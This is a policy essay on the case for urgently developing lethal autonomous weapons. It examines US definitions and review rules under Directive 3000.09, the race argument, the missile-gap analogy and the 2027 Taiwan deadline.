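# The case for developing lethal autonomous robots urgently, and how deadlines drive their procurement

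## What a lethal autonomous robot is, and how the United States approves and buys one

A lethal autonomous robot is a weapon system that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human input. Diplomats and defense officials more often call it a lethal autonomous weapon system. It may be a drone, an uncrewed boat or a gun on a ship's deck, because the category depends on the software's role in choosing the target. The idea dates back at least to the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a flying weapon that waits over an area and then dives onto a target), could already find and destroy radar transmitters by itself. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, this ability arguably makes the Harpy autonomous by the American definition.

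The demand to have such weapons quickly is newer. Some officials, officers, scholars and companies make a race argument, that a state must develop the weapon now because its rivals will do so whether or not it holds back. Others make a window argument, that the weapon must be ready by a certain date because the danger of war is greatest around then. Still others point to jammed radio links in Ukraine, or to the soldiers who would die because of delay. Critics reply that haste gives troops weapons that are not ready. Much of the dispute is about deadline-driven procurement, in which the buyer sets the delivery date first and adjusts requirements, testing or quantity to meet it.

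### What counts as autonomous

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, defines autonomous weapon systems in its policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known to officials as Directive 3000.09. Such a system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. A weapon that can do both without further input is autonomous even if an operator is watching and can call it off.

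A remotely piloted drone, however sophisticated, fails this test because a pilot watching a video feed picks the target and fires. A cruise missile that steers itself to coordinates entered by a planner also fails, because a person decided where it would land. The department calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to attack only what an operator has selected. This broad category includes weapons whose software finds and tracks possible targets, alerts the operator to them, ranks the ones the operator has picked and times the shot.

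The Phalanx gun on American warships meets the definition because it can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without an order for each shot. A sailor would often be too slow. The department classes defensive guns like this as operator-supervised autonomous weapons and, under conditions described below, exempts them from its senior review. The United States has therefore had autonomous weapons for decades, but this is weak evidence about a drone sent to hunt vehicles over land where civilians also drive.

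### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose an operator sees a military truck on her screen and marks it. Shortly before impact, a jammer cuts the link. The drone's software keeps the truck in view and steers the drone into it, and the drone explodes. Directive 3000.09 classifies this drone as semi-autonomous, though a newspaper might well call it autonomous because nobody could have stopped the last seconds of the attack. The directive's definition expressly includes terminal guidance, meaning steering during the final approach, as long as the operator kept control of the decision to select the target. The classification does not depend on whether anyone could still have called off the attack.

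Weapons close to this description are already in use. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones carried software that could correct their course without a signal and pick out targets by computer vision.

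Suppose the truck passes behind a barn, a different truck comes out, and the software locks onto the second one. The software has chosen a target, but the drone would probably still be semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what the weapon is *intended* to attack. The strike would count as a failure, called an "unintended engagement". Now suppose the developer adds a function that makes a drone look for another vehicle of the same type nearby when it loses its target. This drone would need the senior review, even though it could differ from the first only in its software, because one mode in which a drone is meant to choose its own target is enough to require that review.

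The directive is also unclear about groups of targets. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and both readings are plausible.

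How a military uses a weapon also affects whether it counts as autonomous. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, can carry out an entire mission, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. It is harder for outsiders to establish that a weapon attacked without human approval. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U as autonomous, but that is also in doubt. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, states both that nobody has yet fielded end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous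 systems. Anyone who cites the V2U as proof of what a rival possesses should say which of these claims they mean.

The CSIS paper also argues that the definition, though based on function, focuses on the wrong object. The program that gathers sensor data and assigns targets to hundreds of drones may soon also select those targets, and the paper proposes that the directive cover that program as a weapon in its own right. The proposal is reasonable, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems and it is unclear whether targeting software counts as one. But the change would greatly widen the review, possibly to include software on which a whole army depends.

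### From requirement to use

An American weapon begins with a requirement, a statement of what it must be able to do. Combatant commanders, who run forces in a region or for a function such as special operations, identify needs, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff assess them. A requirement might call for a drone that has a given range and is attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it.

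The president then requests money in the budget, and the Pentagon can't spend it unless Congress approves it. According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office that replaced the earlier drone program Replicator, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion.

During development, engineers first build prototypes to find out whether the technology works. The stage the department calls *formal* development starts later, at a decision point named Milestone B for the largest programs and after a preliminary design review for others. Developmental testing checks the design against its specification, mostly under controlled conditions. Weapons that pass it can still fail operational testing, in which ordinary troops use them under realistic combat conditions while someone plays an enemy who jams, hides and deceives.

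The production decision commits the department to buying in quantity. A small first batch usually comes before the operational test, because the testers need weapons to test. For the largest programs, federal law bars full-rate production until the initial operational test is complete. Producing a weapon in quantity before its development and testing are finished is called concurrency. It saves time if the design is sound, but leaves the buyer with a stock of weapons to repair if it is not.

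Fielding means delivering the weapon to military units for operational use. Use is the last stage, when a commander activates the weapon in an operation, under the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command that may soon buy autonomous weapons itself. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners want it to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. Under a memo of November 30, 2026, they were to confer with Congress by the end of December on giving the command authority to acquire weapons. If Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. Giving the command this authority would bring the people who buy autonomous weapons much closer to the people who fight with them.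 It would not exempt the command from Directive 3000.09, which applies to combatant commands as well as the armed services.

### The senior review and its waiver

Directive 3000.09 adds two approvals to this path. Before formal development, three officials must sign: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must sign again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

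At the earlier approval, officials verify that the design will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will keep its attacks within the intended time and area, and will stop or request instructions if it cannot, and that its designers have accounted for risks to people and things that are not targets. There must also be a plan for realistic testing and a preliminary legal review. Before officials approve fielding, tests must have assessed how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Someone must be monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and the lawyers must have completed their review.

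These standards leave much to judgment. The department has never formally defined "appropriate levels", and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with circumstances. The directive's glossary explains minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, not as getting the risk as low as possible.

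An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. For a drone with frequent software updates, someone has to decide whether each update requires a new review.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
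- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

The defensive exemptions cover weapons that select "materiel" targets, such as missiles and drones. A sentry gun that selected human intruders as targets on its own would need the signatures.

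"In cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials named above may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The one-sentence waiver clause contains no test of urgency, no expiry date and no duty to tell Congress or the public. The waiver lifts only the two senior approvals and the checks that belong to them, and separate parts of the directive still require realistic testing and a legal review. But a program with a waiver no longer has to satisfy three senior officials from outside the program that its testing was good enough, which may be the requirement that matters most under a deadline.

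When the department issued the current version of the policy in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The policy grew from 15 pages to 24, and advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the additions, which include a flow chart and a working group to advise programs, helped more than they hindered.

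Little is publicly known about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Later in 2023, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Just Security infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no report to the contrary. That inference seems too strong, because the directive permits any such weapon that the right officials approve. Outsiders also cannot tell how long a review takes or whether one has ever ended in a refusal, which weakens the common complaint from those who want weapons sooner that reviews delay them.

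The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the secretary 90 days to issue an update of Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. That deadline passed on September 3, 2026, so a later text may have replaced the 2023 rules described here. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing of whatever the government adopts.

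A week later, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the secretary about the danger of a revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing. His argument is partly strategic, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes it in more detail. If an autonomous weapon killed allied troops or local civilians, the host country might close its bases or airspace to American forces, and an adversary who knew this would have a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing them.

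A draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 would make the department's existing review a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets and a central file of failures and near misses. The bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It relies on the Pentagon's operational test office for realistic testing, but the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

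### Four meanings of "now"

People who say the United States needs lethal autonomous robots now may mean that it should develop, buy, field or use them now. Developing them means paying for design, prototypes and trials. Buying them means ordering in quantity, fielding them means giving them to units for operational use, and using them means activating them against an enemy. Different people make these decisions, on different evidence, and mistakes become more serious at each stage, from wasting research money on an abandoned prototype to possibly killing the wrong people with a weapon used too early.

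A good reason to use an autonomous weapon next year is also a reason to develop, buy and field it before then, because nobody can use a weapon that no unit has. But a reason to develop one does not by itself justify the later steps. If China is working on autonomous drones, for example, the United States has a reason to research them, if only to learn what they can do and how to defeat them. The case for ordering ten thousand also depends on whether the design is worth producing in that quantity. The case for fielding them requires evidence that troops can rely on them, and the case for using them depends on the particular place, who is in it, and whether a remotely piloted weapon would do the job as well.

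A government can also buy weapons before it fields them. Factories take time to build up, so it might reasonably order drones early and store them until the tests are done, accepting that it may have to rebuild or scrap some of them. And it might field a weapon to deter an enemy while hoping never to use it.

The CSIS paper shows how easily a case for developing autonomous weapons can be confused with a case for fielding them. It warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and cites Russian weapons that learn from every engagement in Ukraine. Yet the remedy it proposes there is to experiment with autonomy in American training and exercises. The directive's definition of fielding explicitly excludes exercises and experiments, so the passage by itself supports developing the weapons now, not fielding them.

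A defender of urgency can answer that the steps are not so separate, because armies learn by using a system. Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield software praised in the same paper, grew one application at a time as soldiers at the front requested features. This is a real reason to field systems early, but it applies better to a digital map, where an error can be noticed and fixed, than to a weapon whose first serious error may be an attack on the wrong people.

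## The argument that rival states will get there first

The most common reason for building lethal autonomous robots quickly is that other states will build them anyway. Spelled out, the race argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rival states are developing lethal autonomous robots.
2. They will continue whether or not the United States holds back.
3. The state that fields such weapons first gains a large military advantage.
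4. That advantage lasts.
5. Therefore the United States must develop them now.

The argument's best-known official advocate is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that the Commission's interim report called the adoption of AI for defense "an urgent national imperative" and pointed to the choices of America's competitors. In 2021, NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that facing rivals who have AI without using it is "an invitation to disaster". The report's chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, supplies the second premise when it rejects a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones".

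In *The Case for Killer Robots*, the engineer Marks (2020) put the argument more bluntly, writing that military AI in the hands of adversaries "necessitates parallel development" and that "lethal AI cannot be banned". But he also wanted human supervision wherever possible, and the Commission wanted rigorous testing. Both argued mainly for development, and neither claimed that a race justifies fielding whatever is ready.

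Officials and companies still make this argument. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in September 2026 that American formations "will be hunted by autonomous systems" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). Two weeks later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expressed the fourth premise in its most ambitious form when he spoke of achieving military dominance "for decades to come" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Palmer Luckey, a founder of Anduril, argued in a 2025 TED talk that the United States could not match China's industrial output with conventional weapons and needed large numbers of autonomous ones.

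If Caine's warning is correct, it is first of all a reason to buy jammers, interceptors and guns that shoot down drones. Some of those defenses would be autonomous, but needing them does not show that the United States also needs drones that hunt people or vehicles.

### What China and Russia are known to have

The first premise is true. China and Russia are both developing weapons with more autonomy, and are fairly open about it. It is far harder to show that either has fielded a lethal autonomous robot.

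China's Atlas is a drone swarm that launches from a ground vehicle. On March 25, 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed the whole system at work for the first time, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The system's owners controlled what viewers saw, and the demonstration does not establish that ordinary units have Atlas or that its drones choose their own targets. A swarm can keep formation and divide up tasks by itself while an operator still selects everything it attacks.

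Liang also summarizes an assessment by CETC, a state-owned electronics company. CETC claims that China is moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment", but warns that "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective". A Chinese defense company has little reason to play down Chinese swarms, so the warning deserves some weight.

Other evidence is weaker. China's military parade of September 3, 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots, but a parade shows only that a state has built a few examples, or convincing models of them. The Commission cited the Blowfish A3, a small armed helicopter drone, but relied on the manufacturer's advertising for the claim that it could carry out autonomous lethal strikes. *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's annual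 report on China called the country's recent buildup "historic", but a military can grow fast without giving its weapons much autonomy. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) recommends studying China's civilian drone companies and research institutes instead. Such data can show what China could build, but not what its troops have.

China's leaders may also be unwilling to delegate the decision to attack. Writers in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, have complained that drone warfare is too fast for the country's chain of command, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers in the field decide. A party that does not trust its officers might also distrust software, or it might trust software more because software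 does not defect. NSCAI raises the second possibility in a footnote about nuclear weapons, where it suggests that leaders might trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order.

Russia's V2U attack drone is the most likely candidate for a fielded system. It has been used in combat, but its autonomy remains in doubt. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that it ran on a Chinese-made minicomputer with a chip from the American company Nvidia. Most of Russia's other drones do not meet the definition. Pilots steer the short-range ones by radio or fiber-optic cable, and the basic Geran-2, which Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies to preset coordinates. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the drones now reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East as "semi-autonomous".

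The Commission's Russian example was a set of "poorly performing" ground robots with limited autonomy, deployed in Syria. The Commission used them to show that Russia sends under-tested weapons into combat. This practice endangers people near the weapons, but it is weak evidence that Russia is winning a race.

Marks offered even less evidence, and nearly all of it concerned AI in general. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, Iran's eighth place in a ranking of influential AI papers, and an investor's claim that Chinese spies had infiltrated Google. He gave no source for his statement that China "is developing killer robots," though he was probably right.

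### The missile gap

The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* accuses the Commission of reviving the Cold War claim of a weapons "gap", with China in place of the Soviet Union. The comparison is worth taking seriously because historians now know what American officials believed then and what weapons the Soviet Union had.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket of the same type. American intelligence agencies judged in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. By August 1960 they had lowered their estimates but disagreed on the figure for mid-1961. The Air Force expected about 200, the CIA about 150, and the Army and Navy about 50. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his presidential campaign that year.

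Photographs from the first American spy satellites then led to a new national estimate in September 1961, which gave the Soviet Union between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational launchers, fewer than the United States had.

The analysts had mostly estimated what Soviet factories *could* produce. The Soviet Union built very few of its first missiles, which were huge and slow to prepare for launch, and waited for better ones, while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass production. Anyone now judging Chinese drones could make the same mistake, because China's factories could clearly produce autonomous drones in enormous numbers and its state television has a strong incentive to make them look formidable.

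The comparison with the missile gap has two limits. First, intelligence agencies sometimes underestimate rivals too. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Second, satellites could photograph missile launchers, but they can't photograph the software that distinguishes an autonomous drone from an identical one under a pilot's control. Overestimates and underestimates of a rival's autonomous weapons might therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

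The American buildup continued after the estimate was corrected. The Kennedy administration ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles well after it knew that the gap did not exist.

### Who gains from urgency

In 1960 the Air Force gave the highest estimate of Soviet missiles, and it would have operated most of the American missiles bought in response. Today several groups could gain money or status if the country believes it is in a race.

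Hegseth wants $50 billion to produce autonomous and robotic systems at scale (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). He is asking for it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The new Autonomous Warfare Command will have a four-star commander, and each armed service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The department is also creating career paths for specialists in autonomy, who will have a professional interest in the weapons' success, as will the people who work in the command and the service components.

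Companies are also close to the decisions. Luckey, whose company sells autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, will co-direct Project Meridian with Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. The project is a Pentagon study of future warfare and the technologies it will require. Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban* pointed out that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Commission, and that its members included Andy Jassy of Amazon's cloud business and Safra Catz, the head of Oracle. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle later won shares of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Marks disclosed in his book that military research offices, Raytheon and Boeing had funded his work.

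None of this shows that they are wrong. The people who build autonomous drones often know the most about what the drones can do, and a government that refused to listen to them would know less. Shipyards and makers of crewed aircraft also have an interest in the decision, because they may lose orders if cheap drones replace their products and would benefit if the Pentagon waited.

During the missile gap debate, the Army and Navy gave the lowest estimate of Soviet missile numbers. They were competing with the Air Force for money, so they had a motive to doubt the threat, but their estimate was also much closer to the truth. An observer who knew each service's interests could have predicted which way it was likely to lean, but photographs were needed to show who was right. The equivalent today would be evidence that neither a seller nor a rival's propagandists produced, such as captured drones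 that independent engineers have examined.

### Would rivals stop?

The Commission had substantial reasons for the second premise. States have not agreed on a definition of the weapons a treaty would ban. They also could not check compliance, because inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside foreign weapons, which no major military is likely to allow. A ban might therefore restrain only the states that choose to honor it.

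States also have reasons for wanting these weapons that are unrelated to their rivals. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, described naval analysts who thought that hundreds of robotic vessels might cost no more than one modern destroyer, and an army that wanted robots to replace soldiers in exposed positions. Klare was warning about a race, but the point supports the race argument. If China's navy wants uncrewed boats because they are cheap, it will still want them if the United States holds back.

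Marks's own historical examples give his argument less support. He credits the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for shooting down nuclear missiles, with helping to end the Cold War. Historians dispute that, but in Marks's account Mikhail Gorbachev offered large concessions at the 1986 Reykjavík summit to get the program stopped. A rival who will trade concessions for American restraint does not fit the claim that rivals will build regardless of what the United States does. Marks also notes that the major powers have not used chemical or biological weapons against each other on the battlefield since the First World War. He explains this by saying that treaties work only "among the honorable", but the states that held back in the Second World War included Nazi Germany.

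The United States and China took a small step toward restraint in November 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

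Read literally, the agreement barely applies to lethal autonomous robots. A general could satisfy the rule by ordering an invasion, then release ten thousand drones that each choose their own targets. Still, the agreement counts against the view that Beijing would never discuss limits. The second premise is probably right about development, because cheating is easy and the weapons have many other attractions. It is less likely to hold for use, since a state can build a weapon and still choose not to use it.

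### How much being first is worth

Some analysts expect the military advantage to be large. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) argues that drone swarms can restore the offense at a time when cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather troops in one place, but only if the swarms come with a clear concept for using them. The history of the tank suggests how much such a concept matters. Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916, but Germany used them to defeat France in 1940, even though it had fewer tanks than its opponents.

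Hegseth made a similar point when he announced the new command. He said the lesson of Ukraine is that an army needs a system built for adaptation, not that one type of drone wins wars. If so, the advantage belongs to the country that learns fastest, which may not be the first to field a particular drone. Early fielding can help an army learn, but a steady supply of improved designs may help it more than a large early purchase.

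The fourth premise is the weakest, and much of the evidence against it comes from its own advocates. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* describes AI as "dual-use, often open-source, and diffusing rapidly". In Mind Matters' *Iran Conflict Shows Why the US Needs Autonomous Lethal AI Weapons*, Marks wrote that the tools for building lethal AI are "cheap and readily available to all". His book adds that every military advance brings countermeasures, and suggests that something as simple as chicken wire could contain a swarm of small drones. The United States held its monopoly on the atomic bomb for only four years, even though the bomb required rare materials and enormous secret factories.

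China is treating the war in Ukraine as a "military laboratory", according to *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026), which traces how quickly Chinese analysts spot innovations and how the military turns them into training, purchases and hardware. China would presumably give an American lead in drones the same attention.

A rival can take an algorithm from a captured drone, but not the factory that makes the drones or the experience of the unit that flies them. China's effort to learn from the war in Ukraine is the most systematic of any outside power, but is limited because China is not fighting there, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026). Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in advanced chips, which might slow its training of large AI models. But the V2U suggests that a small attack drone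 can work with parts that anyone can buy.

A defender of the race argument can drop the fourth premise and say that the United States needs only to avoid falling behind, because it could lose a war during even a brief rival lead. This version is more plausible, but it no longer implies dominance for decades. It supports spending indefinitely to keep pace, and it makes the speed of America's response at least as important as when it starts.

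### The same choice as two different games

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on how the danger of being second compares with the drawbacks of building. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to see what that comparison involves. Suppose the United States and a rival each choose between restraint and building. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the American rank comes first in each cell.

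In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side's favorite outcome is to be the only one with the weapons:

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by building whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or builds (2 against 1). The rival reasons in the same way, so both build and end up with 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. The second premise isn't necessary here, because the United States should build even if it is certain that the rival would stop.

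In a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone, each side would most like neither to have the weapons:

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival builds, the United States still does best by building too. But if the rival restrains, the United States now does better by restraining too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3). The payoffs alone no longer show that the United States must build. That conclusion also requires good reason to expect the rival to build, so the argument now depends on the second premise.

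The tables differ only in whether a state would rather be the only one with the weapons or have nobody possess them. The fourth premise matters here because sole possession is very attractive if it lasts for decades. If the rival catches up after a year, the builder gets one year of advantage, and then both states have paid for the weapons and must live with their accidents. A government that expected this might well prefer mutual restraint. It would still have to consider the rival's preferences, because a rival with those in the first table will build anyway.

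A stag hunt does not make restraint safe, either. If the ranks are treated as amounts and *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better if *p* is above one half. But if being the only side without the weapons would mean losing a war, and the 1 is therefore replaced with −5, restraint is better only if *p* is above seven eighths, and few American officials would be that confident about China.

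The Commission seems to have confused a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt. It urged the United States, Russia and China to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and called the situation "a classic prisoner's dilemma". Yet it argued that states confident of one another's restraint would have less incentive to build risky command systems themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma they would build them anyway. The Commission was describing a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the others to, and so it accepted that reassurance could work better than a race for at least one kind of autonomous system.

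Real governments have more than two choices. The United States could develop and test autonomous weapons without fielding them. If a rival suddenly fielded its own, the United States would then be weeks or months behind instead of years. In the example above, if this raised the worst outcome from −5 back to 1, the confidence needed for restraint would fall from seven eighths to one half. The government could also decide before a war when such weapons may kill. Wetzel (2022), an Air Force fellow at the Atlantic Council, argued for this in *‘Killer robots’ are coming. Is the US ready for the consequences?*, with the decision made after extensive testing and the results made public.

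China may not be able to tell a tested design held in reserve from a weapon about to enter service. The Commission wanted the Defense and Energy Departments to find ways to show other countries that an autonomous weapon works as intended without revealing its secrets. Until they exist, China has little reason to see stored, tested American drones as a sign of restraint.

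## The argument from a date: 2027 and a possible war over Taiwan

The window argument adds a deadline to the race argument. According to this argument, a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, is most likely around a particular date, usually given as 2027. Large ships and aircraft ordered now will arrive after that date, but factories can build cheap autonomous weapons before it. The conclusion is that the United States should buy and field those weapons at once, even if they are flawed, because excellent weapons would be useless if they arrived after the war.

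The fullest recent case is *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations report by Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026). Michael Horowitz, one of its five authors, led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09. The report gives the United States a "two-year window" from August 2026. The war with Iran used up many American interceptors and precision munitions, which will take years to replace. *Out of Ammo* recommends "precise mass", meaning drones, missiles and sensors cheap enough to buy in bulk. Its best example is LUCAS, a $35,000 attack drone that copies an Iranian design, flies about 2,000 kilometers and has already been used in combat against Iran. The report urges the Pentagon to put schedule ahead of cost and quality, and accepts that some of the purchases will fail.

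The argument is older than the Iran war. In *Navy Needs More Robotic Vessels to Take on China*, Low (2023) listed a bomber, a hypersonic missile and a submarine that were still years from full service, and warned that China might not wait until the 2030s for them to be ready. Low proposed filling the gap with uncrewed vessels.

A shortage of time is a reason to buy weapons that factories can make quickly, but these need not be autonomous. A drone that flies to preset coordinates is quick to build. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a much more sophisticated uncrewed jet, will not begin to reach units until 2029, according to Doshi and colleagues, so it would also arrive too late for a war in 2027. To justify autonomous weapons, an advocate must also argue that jamming would cut operators off from their drones or that there would be too few operators.

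### Where 2027 comes from

The 2027 date goes back largely to one answer by Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US Indo-Pacific Command, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on March 9, 2021. According to the transcript, he had just asked for full funding of a $4.6 billion program to strengthen American forces in the region. Senator Dan Sullivan then listed a year of aggressive Chinese behavior and asked how it affected Davidson's timeline for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Davidson replied that Taiwan was clearly one of China's ambitions and that the threat "is manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years".

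Six years from that hearing is March 2027. Davidson's answer did not mention a Chinese plan or an invasion. Republic World (2021), an Indian news site, later quoted him as saying that the threat "will manifest" in that time, which sounds more like a forecast. Dominguez (2021) reported for the defense publisher Janes that Davidson's broader worry was that a worsening military balance might embolden China. On that view, the danger depends partly on what military equipment the United States buys.

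The second source is intelligence that William Burns, then director of the CIA, described in February 2023. He said that Xi Jinping had instructed China's military, the People's Liberation Army, to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in that year or any other. That year is also the army's centenary. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a study from the Center for a New American Security, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) call the date "simply an internal benchmark", though they take it as a sign of how serious the threat is.

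An order to be ready gives generals a target, but attacking would take a separate decision, which Xi could make later or never. The Pentagon's annual report on China, published on December 23, 2025, makes this distinction. According to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), the report found China well on its way to being able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan by 2027 if Xi orders one. Erickson (2026) notes in *Latest Pentagon Report* that the Pentagon saw this progress continuing despite extensive purges of China's military leadership.

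In its March 2026 annual threat assessment, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) judged that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. It described the Chinese military's progress as "steady but uneven" and reported that Chinese officials see an invasion as extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervenes.

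The two documents are compatible, because the Pentagon was describing an ability and the intelligence agencies an intention. Bryce Barros, a defense analyst in Taiwan, told TaiwanPlus' *China Has No Plans To Invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) that the emphasis on 2027 confuses ability with intention. China specialists told The Washington Times (2026) that the agencies' judgment about China's intention was faulty, and The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that it understates China's strategy toward Taiwan. There is also good reason to plan around what China can do, because intentions are harder to observe than landing craft and Xi could change his mind much faster than the United States could build a fleet of drones.

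John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued in December 2025 that because Xi had ordered his military to be ready by 2027, "2026 is an urgent year to build deterrence" (Taipei Times, 2025). The order suggests when the danger might start to rise, but it is weaker evidence that the danger will peak around 2027, because an army that is ready in 2027 will presumably still be ready in 2029. The danger would peak then only if something reduced it afterwards. The likeliest candidate is American recovery, as new munitions, aircraft and submarines arrive near the end of the decade. The period of greatest danger would then run from China's readiness to America's recovery. This is plausible, but either date could move by years.

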